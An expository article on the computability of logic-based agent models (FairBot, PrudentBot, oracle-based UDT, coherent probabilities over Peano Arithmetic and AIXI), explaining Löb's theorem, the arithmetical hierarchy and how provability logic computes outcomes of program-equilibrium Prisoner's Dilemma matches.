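# Can logic-based models of agents be computed?

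## What a logic-based agent is and what running one requires

A logic-based agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker whose beliefs or choices depend on what follows from a set of axioms. Some of these agents act only after proving a theorem about their situation, while others believe every consequence of their beliefs. The models draw on mathematical logic and game theory, and AI safety researchers have used them to study how one reasoning system could predict, trust or cooperate with another. They are attractive because researchers can prove exact theorems about them, but many of the definitions require more computation than any real machine could carry out, and some require answers that no machine could compute, however long it ran.

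### Proofs as strings and as numbers

A formal theory is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further sentences. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers. A proof in PA is a finite string of symbols divided into lines, where each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a program can do it. A program can also list every proof by writing out all strings of length 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, and keeping the ones that pass the check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) describes this procedure for first-order logic in general.

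PA is only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to express facts about proofs in it. He gave every formula and proof a code number, so that checking a proof becomes a calculation. So there is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p is the code of a correct proof of the formula with code x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses this formula to define a sentence φ as provable when some number p codes a proof of φ. The arithmetical sentence expressing that φ is provable is usually written □φ.

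It is easy to confuse □φ with another expression, PA ⊢ φ. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains, PA ⊢ φ is an assertion that a mathematician makes from outside the theory: a finite proof of φ exists. □φ is a sentence inside the theory, and it can appear as a line in one of PA's own proofs. The logician Martin Löb identified three facts that connect the two:

1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
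2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Nothing on this list lets us infer φ from □φ. Mathematicians who trust PA accept "if φ is provable, then φ" for every φ, because they believe that PA proves only truths. By Löb's theorem, PA itself proves that implication only when it already proves φ.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem (1955) states that if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ. In other words, PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it proves φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows when φ is a false sentence such as 0 = 1. Because PA refutes 0 = 1, proving □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 would amount to proving that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove 0 = 1, so PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

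The proof uses Gödel's diagonal lemma to construct a sentence B that refers to its own provability, such that PA ⊢ B ↔ (□B → φ). The proof also assumes that PA ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. From the definition of B and Löb's first two facts, PA proves □B → (□□B → □φ).
2. The third fact gives □B → □□B, so PA proves □B → □φ.
3. With the supposition, PA proves □B → φ.
4. That is the right-hand side of the definition of B, so PA proves B.
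5. By the first fact PA proves □B, and by step 3 it proves φ.

These steps are a recipe. Given a written proof of □φ → φ, anyone can follow them and write down a proof of φ.

### Two FairBots

The standard example in this field is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) and neither can influence the other's choice. The payoffs below are one common set, with the row player's payoff first.

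| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, although they would have gotten 2 each by cooperating. The game is one-shot, so neither player can reward or punish the other later.

The analysis changes if the players are programs and each receives the other's source code before it moves. A simple program called CliqueBot cooperates exactly when its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and no opponent can exploit them. But CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself that differs only in formatting. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied FairBot, which considers its opponent's behavior instead of requiring identical code. FairBot cooperates exactly when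 it proves, in PA, that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is not obvious, since each needs a proof about a program that also needs a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains why one might expect both to defect. Cooperation seems to need an endless chain of proofs about proofs, which no finite string could contain. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

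1. From the two source codes, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. So PA proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Putting these together, PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

The proof that each program is looking for exists, each finds it, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. They attribute the asymmetry between cooperation and defection to FairBot's rule, which requires a proof to cooperate and defects by default. If each program instead defects exactly when it proves that its opponent defects, the same five steps lead to mutual defection. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it also covers FairBots written in different programming languages. One weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally,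 even though defecting would earn it an extra point.

FairBot is defined to cooperate if a proof exists and defect otherwise, but a program that searches for the proof may never stop. Against another FairBot, an unlimited search ends because there is a proof to find. Against a program that always defects, there is no proof, so the search runs through longer and longer strings and FairBot never reaches the instruction to defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore prove their theorems about formulas of PA rather than algorithms. An agent in their sense "cooperates" when a certain arithmetical sentence is true, whether or not any machine could find that out. They call this a "bait-and-switch" and defend it by noting that Löb's theorem has versions for proofs of limited length. *Modal Combat*, an informal introduction, gives FairBot a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any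 given program ever stops. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes the 2014 agents as "non-computable logical entities" and replaces FairBot with FairBot_k, which searches only proofs of at most k symbols and so always stops.

### Three jobs for logic in a model of an agent

FairBot uses logic to choose. It puts one question to the theory, whether a particular sentence has a proof, and acts on the answer.

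Other models use logic to specify an agent's beliefs. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of a box with one input chute and two output chutes, containing a complicated machine that sends a ball to one of the two outputs. In standard probability theory, a reasoner can be unsure which machine the box contains, but cannot know the machine exactly and still be unsure where the ball will come out. This is because the theory assumes logical omniscience, which means that the reasoner believes every logical consequence of what it believes. Real reasoners routinely know exactly how something works and are still unsure what it will do. A model of this kind requires much more than FairBot, since it needs the right answer on infinitely many sentences at once.

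In a third family of models, an agent may rewrite itself or build a successor only after proving that the change is safe. Löb's theorem makes this difficult. Suppose a parent agent and its successor both reason in PA, and the successor will take any action it can prove safe. To approve the successor in general, the parent needs to prove "if the successor can prove this action safe, then the action is safe", which has the form □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe itself. It would have to do the successor's reasoning in advance, which leaves little point in building a more capable successor. Soares and Fallenstein call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It also affects Gödel machines, a design from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group for programs that rewrite themselves by theorem proving, according to a reply in the online discussion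 of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*. More computing power does not help, because the proof the parent needs does not exist for an action that PA cannot prove safe.

### What a machine can compute and what anyone can afford

Four terms from the theory of computation sort these demands.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | An algorithm stops with the right answer in every case. | A program can decide whether a sentence has a PA proof of at most k symbols by checking every string that short. |
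| Semi-decidable | An algorithm stops and answers "yes" in every case where that is right, but may run forever in the others. | A program can confirm that PA proves a sentence by listing proofs until one of them ends in it. |
| Limit computable | An algorithm makes a series of guesses that settle on the right answer, though one may never know when. | To judge whether a program ever stops, guess "never" and change the guess if it does. |
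| Tractable | An algorithm gives the answer in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. | A program can check a written-out proof line by line in time polynomial in its length. |

The University of Toronto course notes *Computability and Noncomputability* use "semi-decidable" for what other authors call "recognizable" or "recursively enumerable".

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. Deciding what PA proves is at least as hard. If a program stops, PA can prove that it does by verifying the finite run, and if PA proves only truths, it never proves that an endless run stops. An algorithm that decided what PA proves would therefore also decide which programs stop. So FairBot's provability test is semi-decidable but not computable.

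FairBot's choice is, however, limit computable. A machine can answer "defect" provisionally and switch to "cooperate" if it finds a proof, so its answer changes at most once and is eventually correct for good. This helps little in a game with a deadline, because a player who must move now cannot tell whether "defect" is provisional or final. Limit computability is more useful to an agent that can keep revising its answers. Soares and Fallenstein want starting probabilities for mathematical sentences that a limited reasoner could approximate roughly at first and then refine. They also report a proof by Sawin and Demski that one otherwise attractive proposal cannot be approximated in this way.

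Whether a model is computable in principle is a separate question from whether it is practical to run, and the answers can differ in either direction. FairBot_k is computable for every k. But an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10^130 strings of length 100, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 10^84 as significantly more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Trying every string is therefore infeasible even for proofs of a few lines. The definition leaves open whether a cleverer search would do better in practice.

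An uncomputable problem can still have many easy cases. No algorithm solves the halting problem for every program, but compilers and model checkers analyze most of the programs people write.

Tractability is the usual mathematical measure of whether a computation is practical, but it is a rough one. A method that takes n^1000 steps on a problem of size n counts as tractable but is useless. Tractability is a better guide in natural cases. A method that takes 17n steps handles a problem of size one billion in under a minute, while one that takes 2^n steps may not finish within a human lifetime at size one hundred.

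Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that even the finite versions of their agents may need "intractably long computations". They present their theorems as evidence that a better decision theory is possible, not that it is practical.

### Why researchers chose logic, and what critics can object to

Much of the work on logic-based agents comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Soares and Fallenstein wrote their agenda. They argue for starting with logic despite these costs because, when mistakes could be catastrophic, designers should not only test a system but also understand exactly what problem it solves and why it can be expected to solve it. They compare this to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, since no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches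 the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody can build that tree, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to say what a practical chess program approximates or why its shortcuts should work.

Their more specific reason for using formal proof is that engineers already use formal logic where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and an agent about to rewrite itself might need the same standard. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces an expository note by Patrick LaVictoire, adds that Löb's theorem shows in its simplest form what happens when "an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe". Soares and Fallenstein grant that practical agents will have to reason under uncertainty instead of proving everything, but they answer that many of the same obstacles reappear in early probabilistic versions of the logic. A commenter on the forum page *Löb's Theorem*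 dates MIRI's main effort on the Löbian obstacle to roughly 2011 to 2016, and considers the topic much less important since the invention of logical inductors, which assign probabilities to sentences not yet proved or refuted.

The chess comparison is weaker than it may seem. Shannon's ideal player is impractical but computable, because the game tree is finite and a large enough machine could search all of it. No machine, however large, could run unbounded FairBot. The comparison holds only if limited versions of these agents keep the behavior that made the ideal interesting, and that has to be shown for each model.

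There are also three objections of principle. First, the models are defined in terms of infinite objects, such as all proofs or all consequences of a set of beliefs, while any agent we build will be finite. Second, some of these objects are non-constructive. A theorem establishes that a suitable oracle, or a complete and consistent extension of PA, exists, but does not show how to produce one, so an engineer cannot build from it. Third, the relevant facts are unobservable. Someone who watches a proof search for a million years can learn that no proof has turned up yet, but not that none exists. It is therefore unclear how an agent could learn such a fact from experience, or how an experiment could test a model that depends on it.

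One of these objections can apply to a model when another does not. For example, two FairBots cooperate because there is a finite proof that they do, and the proof of Löb's theorem shows how to write it down. But FairBot defects against a program that always defects because, of the infinitely many possible strings, none is a proof that the program cooperates.

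## Finding how far a model is from being computable

Some uncomputable problems are much further from computable than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by the quantifiers ("there exists" and "for all") needed to state them. Placing a model of an agent in this hierarchy often takes only a few lines of work, and its position shows whether any program can approximate it, given unlimited time.

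### Counting the quantifiers

The procedure has five steps.

1. Write what the agent must find out as a yes/no question about an input that varies. An example is "does program e ever stop?"
2. Restate the question as a series of quantifiers followed by something a program can check. The example becomes "there exists a number t such that e stops within t steps".
3. Cross out any quantifier with a computable limit, because a program can try every case. Merge neighboring quantifiers of the same kind, because a search for two numbers is a search for one pair.
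4. Count the quantifiers that remain. If there are n of them and the first is "there exists", the problem is in the class Σₙ. If the first is "for all", it is in Πₙ.
5. Look for other ways to state the question. If it has both a Σₙ form and a Πₙ form, it is in Δₙ, which is a smaller class than either.

The halting problem is in Σ₁. The question "does e stop on every input?" can be written as "for all x there exists t such that e stops on x within t steps", so it is in Π₂.

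The lowest classes match terms from the previous section: Δ₁ contains the computable problems, Σ₁ the semi-decidable ones, and Δ₂ the limit computable ones. For a Π₁ problem, a program can confirm every "no" but not every "yes". Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), identifies Δ₂ as the highest level that an ordinary machine can approach. Beyond it, even a series of improving guesses requires a halting oracle. By Post's theorem, a problem is in Σ₂ exactly when a program with a halting oracle can semi-decide it, and each further level needs an oracle for the level below.

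A formula gives only an upper bound on a problem's difficulty, since a simpler formula may exist. To show that the problem is no easier than its formula suggests, one translates a problem already known to be that hard into it. A problem is Σₙ-hard if each Σₙ problem can be translated into it by a program, and Πₙ-hard is defined the same way for Πₙ problems.

The varying input in step 1 matters because any single yes/no question is trivially computable. Either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, face the same problem with agents that live for a fixed number m of steps. Such an agent has only finitely many possible policies, so some finite program contains the best one. They therefore rank the function that takes m as input and returns the best policy.

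### FairBot and the halting oracle

FairBot cooperates with its opponent X if there exists a number p that codes a PA proof of "X cooperates with FairBot". A program can check any given p, so this condition has one unbounded quantifier and is in Σ₁. FairBot defects if every p fails to code such a proof, so defection is in Π₁. A search for proofs can therefore establish that FairBot cooperates but never that it defects. FairBot_k limits the length of p, which removes the unbounded quantifier and puts its choice in Δ₁.

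Computing FairBot's choice is also as hard as the halting problem. For any program e, let Xₑ be an opponent that runs e and cooperates if e stops. If PA proves only truths, then e stops exactly when PA proves that Xₑ cooperates, for the reason given in the previous section. A program that computed FairBot's choice against every opponent would therefore solve the halting problem.

A halting oracle is enough to compute the choice. The oracle determines whether a program that searches for the proof, and stops when it finds one, ever stops. FairBot cooperates if the program stops and defects otherwise. More complicated agents may combine the answers to several queries about provability, but if the number of queries is fixed, their choices stay in Δ₂. A machine without an oracle can start from the assumption that none of the proofs exists and correct its output at most once per query.

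Whether PA proves a sentence is a Σ₁ question, whatever the sentence is about, because a proof is a finite string. For example, whether a program stops on every input is a Π₂ question, but whether PA proves that it does is only Σ₁. Agents that act on provability are therefore lower in the arithmetical hierarchy than agents that would have to act on truth.

It also avoids a circularity. An ordinary halting oracle answers questions only about programs that do not themselves use the oracle. Two agents with oracles could not simply ask it what the other will do. But a proof search is an ordinary program, even if the sentence it tries to prove is about agents with oracles. (Reflective oracles relax this restriction by sometimes answering at random, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that some of them are limit computable.)

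### Decision theories defined with an oracle

Some proof-based decision theories include a halting oracle in their definition. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a forum post whose author credits the idea jointly to Vladimir Nesov, gives a short example. UDT stands for updateless decision theory. In this version, the world is a program U, the agent is a subprogram A, and the agent knows the source code of both. It uses the oracle only to find out what a formal theory S, such as PA, can prove. It follows three rules:

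1. If S proves that A does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if A takes a, then U pays u". If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

The post applies this to Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000, and a second holds $1,000,000 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the second box, and nothing otherwise. S can prove from the code of U that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. Suppose S also proved that taking one box pays $42. The two payoffs for taking one box contradict each other, so S would prove that the agent does not take one box. By rule 1 the agent would then take one box, and S would have proved something false. If S proves only truths, each action therefore has exactly one provable payoff, and the agent takes one box.

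Rule 1 solves a real problem, though it looks perverse. If S can prove that the agent will not take one box, then "if A takes one box, U pays nothing" is also provable, because an implication is true whenever its first half is false. An agent that finds this proof first may therefore take both boxes. An earlier formalization searched only for proofs up to a certain length. The post objects that this limit is a "magic constant" that nothing in the world program determines.

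The oracle is essential because no ordinary program can follow rule 1 exactly, if S proves only truths. Suppose a program did, and stopped with some action. S could verify the run and so prove that the program takes none of the other actions. By rule 1 the program would then have to take one of them, which contradicts what S proved. A program can still approximate the agent's choice from outside, since the choice depends on finitely many questions about provability and is in Δ₂. But anyone who wants to build the agent itself has to change its definition, for example by applying rule 1 only to short proofs.

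These levels describe the worst case over all opponents or worlds. *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial on agents of this kind, translates some of them into formulas of provability logic. If the world also has a suitable translation, an ordinary program can compute what the agent does, even though the agent's definition refers to an oracle.

### Coherent probabilities over PA

An agent that assigns probabilities to sentences has to determine, for every sentence φ and every fraction q, whether P(φ) is greater than q. *No good logical conditional probability* defines P as coherent if the probabilities of a list of sentences add up to 1 whenever the theory proves that exactly one of them is true. So every theorem has probability 1, and P(φ) and P(¬φ) add up to 1.

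No program can compute a coherent P over PA. Suppose a program could return P(φ) to any accuracy we asked for. We could then use it to build a theory as follows.

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Let ψ be the conjunction of the sentences accepted so far, starting with 0 = 0, which has probability 1.
2. Take the next sentence φ. By coherence, P(ψ ∧ φ) + P(ψ ∧ ¬φ) = P(ψ). Since P(ψ) is positive, at least one of the two terms on the left is positive.
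3. Compute both terms more and more accurately until one of them is definitely above zero. Accept φ or ¬φ accordingly, add it to ψ, and return to step 2.

Step 3 always ends, because it searches for a positive number and never has to confirm that a number is exactly zero. The resulting theory is complete, meaning it contains either φ or ¬φ for every φ. It contains every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and we never accept it. It is also consistent. If the accepted sentences contradicted PA, PA would prove ¬ψ at some stage, and ψ would have probability 0. The theory is computable, since we can check whether it contains a sentence by running the procedure until it reaches that sentence.

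But no such theory exists, because Gödel (1931) and Rosser (1936) proved that every consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can list is incomplete. The same argument rules out a program that only approaches the probabilities from below. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ), lower bounds on P(¬φ) give upper bounds on P(φ), and having both upper and lower bounds would make P computable.

A small change to the construction gives a limit computable P. The new construction goes through the same list, but accepts φ if it is consistent with PA and the sentences already accepted, and ¬φ otherwise. Consistency is a Π₁ property, because it means that no proof of a contradiction exists. A machine can assume that each sentence is consistent and revise its choices when it finds a contradiction. Each revision permanently rules out one pattern of choices, so the machine revises its choices for the first n sentences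 fewer than 2ⁿ times. Giving the accepted sentences probability 1 and the rest probability 0 yields a coherent P.

This P assigns probability 0 or 1 even to sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes. To get a less extreme P, we can go through the sentences in a random order and let P(φ) be the probability that φ ends up in the theory. This P is also limit computable.

Limit computability guarantees only that the estimates for any fixed sentence eventually converge. At any given moment, many of the estimates may be incoherent, and there is no general way to tell which are close to final. The final probabilities also include no uncertainty about the outputs of programs that halt. PA can prove the output of any such program, so P gives that output probability 1 even if the program would run for a billion years. An agent with these beliefs would know where the ball comes out of Soares and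 Fallenstein's box. Describing a reasoner that does not know yet requires a theory of the intermediate estimates, which logical inductors provide.

### AIXI as a comparison

AIXI is an idealized reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It is not a logic-based agent in the sense used here, because it proves no theorems about its situation. But it is a useful comparison because it is also uncomputable, and Leike and Hutter have worked out its place in the hierarchy in detail.

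At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It begins with a positive weight for every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. It predicts what will happen next with the weighted average of these environments, ξ = Σ w_ν ν, where w_ν is the weight of environment ν. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose well later. Later rewards usually count for less in this total.

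AIXI's learning method comes from Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by considering all the programs that could have produced it. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that a machine can approximate the probability of a string from below by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's share whenever it produces the string. Predicting the next symbol requires dividing one such probability by another. The quotient may go up or down as the estimates improve, but it converges, so the predictions are limit computable.

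Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal programming language sets its weights. Suppose a program computed AIXI's actions. Then another program could run an environment that gives a reward of 0 while the agent acts as AIXI would, and 1 at every step after the agent first acts differently. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight w. As AIXI follows its policy and keeps receiving 0, the reward it expects from continuing falls below w. But an action that AIXI would not take has an expected value of at least w. AIXI would therefore have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

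Two features of the definition push AIXI further up the scale. One is how it treats ties. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.7. A machine's estimates might be 0.699 and 0.701 at one moment and the reverse at the next. The lead may keep changing forever, so the machine's guess about AIXI's action never settles. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which action β always earns the full reward and action α earns as much only if a chosen Π₂ statement is true. An optimal agent that knows the environment and prefers α in ties takes α exactly when the statement is true. Computing its choices therefore requires deciding whether Π₂ statements are true, which is not limit computable.

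The other feature is an odd definition of value. In AIXI's original definition for an unlimited future, a reward counts only if the environment continues forever. *On the Computability of AIXI* gives an example in which α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while β gives a tiny reward and the environment continues with no further reward. An agent using the original definition chooses β, although α gives more reward. This definition also requires an extra quantifier, because the estimated value can rise or fall as one looks further ahead.

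Leike and Hutter's approximable version changes both features. It uses a recursive definition of value, which counts every reward whether or not the environment later ends. Since rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only add to the total, and this makes the value limit computable. The agent also only has to be ε-optimal, meaning that its policy's value is always within a small margin ε of the best. A machine that approximates this agent can keep its current choice of action until another action's estimated value is clearly higher, and it switches only finitely often because the estimates converge. Each change lowers the upper bound by one level, from Δ₄ to Δ₃ and then to Δ₂, so the agent is limit computable even with an unlimited future. The agent can still get close to optimal, because ε can shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate.

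Other papers often state the negative result more strongly than the proofs justify. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that AIXI "is not even limit computable", and Leike and Hutter's own abstract states the result just as generally. But their proof covers only the original definition with an unlimited future, and only for particular choices of the universal language. They show that exact AIXI with the recursive definition is in Δ₃ and, for some languages, is at least as hard as the halting problem. These bounds leave open whether it is limit computable. The abstract of the journal version, *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, accordingly mentions matching lower bounds only "in most cases".

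Leike and Hutter propose limit computability as a minimum standard for any ideal agent, because an ideal that nobody can approximate would be "useless to guide practical research". The standard is reasonable, but a model can fail it because of an unimportant detail, as AIXI does over which of two equally good actions to take. It therefore makes sense to check whether a slightly weaker version passes before rejecting a model. A model that passes may still be impractical. ε-optimal AIXI passes, but it considers every possible program, and nobody can say how long its estimates take to settle. AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of those programs, is computable but still far too slow to use.

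Even agents that don't use proofs or consider all programs can be uncomputable. Engineers often use partially observable Markov decision processes to model planning by an agent that cannot see the full state of its surroundings. Leike and Hutter point out that planning in these models is undecidable in general.

### The models compared

| Model | Level | What the level allows in practice |
|---|---|---|
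| FairBot_k | Δ₁ | A program always finds the choice, though the search may be far too long to run. |
| Unbounded FairBot | Σ₁ to cooperate, Π₁ to defect | A program can confirm that FairBot cooperates, but a search for proofs can never confirm that it defects. |
| UDT with a halting oracle | Δ₂ | A program can make guesses that settle on the agent's choice, but no program can follow the agent's rules exactly. |
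| Coherent probabilities over PA | Never Δ₁; some are Δ₂ | For the Δ₂ ones, a program's estimates converge, with no general way to tell how close they are. |
| ε-optimal AIXI, recursive value | Δ₂; for some universal languages, not Δ₁ | A program's guesses about each action settle, after an unknown time. |
| Exact AIXI, recursive value | Δ₃; never Δ₁ | A program can estimate the value of each action, but its guess about the best one may never settle if there is a tie. |
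| Exact AIXI, original value and unlimited future | Δ₄; for some universal languages, not Δ₂ | For those languages, no program's guesses settle on the right action in every case. |

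## Computing the outcome between two provers exactly

No program can compute FairBot's choice against every opponent, but an ordinary program can calculate the exact outcome if the opponent also bases its choice only on what PA can prove about the players. For simple agents, a person can do it by hand. Barasz and colleagues write each agent as a formula in a logic of provability and solve the formulas using known theorems about that logic, so they don't have to search for proofs.

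### Provability logic

Provability logic (GL, after Gödel and Löb) describes how □ behaves without looking inside the sentences it applies to. Its formulas contain letters such as p, which stand for unspecified sentences, along with ⊤ (true), ⊥ (false), the usual connectives and □. They contain no numbers and no quantifiers. The axioms are the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic and all formulas of these two forms:

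- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

The second is Löb's theorem, stated inside the theory. GL has two rules: from A and A → B, infer B; and from A, infer □A.

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that these few principles are complete for PA. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained from it by replacing the letters with arithmetical sentences and reading □ as provability in PA. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a decidable logic therefore captures an interesting part of an undecidable theory, so a program can decide whether PA proves all the sentences obtained this way from a given formula.

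### Agents as formulas

Let [X(Y)] be the sentence "X cooperates with Y". A modal agent is an agent X whose choice against any opponent Z is given by a fixed formula φ of GL:

[X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)], [Z(Y₁)], …, [Z(Yₙ)])

Here Y₁ to Yₙ are simpler modal agents that serve as third parties, so X may consider how Z treats X and how Z treats them. Every sentence about Z's behavior must be inside a □, because X can respond only to what is provable about Z. An agent that considers no third parties has rank 0. Any other agent has a higher rank than every third party it considers, which prevents an endless regress of agents defined by each other.

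| Agent | When it cooperates with X | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot (CB) | Always | ⊤ |
| DefectBot (DB) | Never | ⊥ |
| FairBot (FB) | PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. | □[X(FB)] |
| PrudentBot (PB) | PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot. | □[X(PB)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DB)]) |

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom ¬□⊥, which expresses that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies the sentence, so PrudentBot's formula can be written using only PA's □.

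FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, and Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct this. PrudentBot's second condition tests whether the opponent would defect against DefectBot. If the opponent would cooperate instead, as CooperateBot does, PrudentBot defects against it and scores the extra point.

The paper defends exploiting an opponent that always cooperates, though this may seem unkind. It argues that many things in the world are in effect CooperateBots, because they affect us without predicting what we do. One example is a cold virus that could have mutated into something worse but did not. Nobody thinks that a sick person should reward the virus by infecting friends. If we care about the opponent's welfare, however, the payoffs change and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

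### Removing the circularity

When FairBot plays itself, its formula becomes p ↔ □p, where p is "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Because p appears on both sides, it is not obvious that the formula determines whether FairBot cooperates.

Without the □, the rules might not determine a single outcome. If each of two players cooperates exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the rules. If one player copies the other's choice while the other does the opposite of the first, no outcome does. Barasz and colleagues report that an earlier approach by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in which strategies depend directly on each other's outputs, often has several solutions or none.

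The fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, rules out both problems for modal agents. If every p in a formula A(p) is inside a □, then there is a formula B without p such that GL proves B ↔ A(B), and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. For example, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem uses a sentence p that is equivalent to its own unprovability, p ↔ ¬□p. The fixed point is ¬□⊥, so Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA. The fixed point of p ↔ □p is ⊤, so FairBot cooperates with itself.

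Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to matches in order of rank. They first solve the matches against the simplest third parties, then substitute the results into the formulas for the more complicated ones. At the end, each player's choice is equivalent to a closed formula, which contains only ⊤, ⊥, connectives and □. Two agents with the same formula get the same results against every modal agent, even if their source code differs.

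### The chain of worlds

We can evaluate a closed formula on an infinite chain of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each world assigns true or false to every closed formula by three rules:

1. ⊤ is true and ⊥ is false at every world.
2. The connectives have their usual truth tables within each world.
3. □φ is true at world n if φ is true at every world before n.

There are no worlds before 0, so □φ is true at world 0 for every φ, including ⊥. At world 0, it is as if PA proved everything. □⊥ is false at all later worlds, because ⊥ is false at world 0. □□⊥ is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false afterwards. In general, ⊥ with n boxes in front of it, written □ⁿ⊥, is true at the first n worlds and false at the rest.

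The forum post *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses the same chain for other games. The tutorial *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares using worlds to using truth tables in ordinary logic. A truth table shows whether a formula is a tautology without anyone writing a proof, and the worlds do the same for formulas about provability.

The chain also lets us skip the calculation of fixed points. The opponent's choices appear only inside boxes in a modal agent's formula, so the formula's value at world n depends only on the values of those choices at earlier worlds. We can therefore fill in world 0 for every match, then world 1, and so on, and each entry has only one possible value.

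The outcome of the match is the value that persists along the chain. To see why, suppose that PA proves only truths. Then ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and all the longer versions are false as statements of arithmetic. Bou and Joosten (2011), in *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard*, cite a theorem that every closed formula of GL is equivalent to a combination of these sentences using "and", "or" and "not". Each formula needs only finitely many of these sentences, and far enough along the chain those are all false, as they are in arithmetic, so the formula has its correct value.

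The earlier worlds show how strong a theory has to be to prove the outcome. PA+n proves a closed formula exactly when the formula is true at world n and every later world. PA itself proves only those that are true at every world.

### Four matches

The table below shows the calculations for FairBot's matches with itself and DefectBot, and for PrudentBot's matches with FairBot and CooperateBot. T means true and F means false.

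| Sentence | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | T | F | F | F |
| **[FB(FB)]** | T | T | T | T |
| **[FB(DB)]** | T | F | F | F |
| ¬□⊥ → ¬[FB(DB)] | T | T | T | T |
| [FB(PB)] | T | T | T | T |
| **[PB(FB)]** | T | T | T | T |
| ¬□⊥ → ¬[CB(DB)] | T | F | F | F |
| **[PB(CB)]** | T | T | F | F |

When FairBot plays FairBot, the formula is p ↔ □p. At world 0, □p is true because there are no earlier worlds, so p is true. At world 1, □p is true because p is true at world 0, so p is true again. The same happens at every later world, so FairBot cooperates.

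**FairBot with DefectBot.** DefectBot's cooperation is ⊥, so FairBot's formula is □⊥. This is true at world 0 and false afterwards, so FairBot defects. PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects, but PA cannot, because it would have to prove that it has no proof of "DefectBot cooperates", and therefore that it is consistent.

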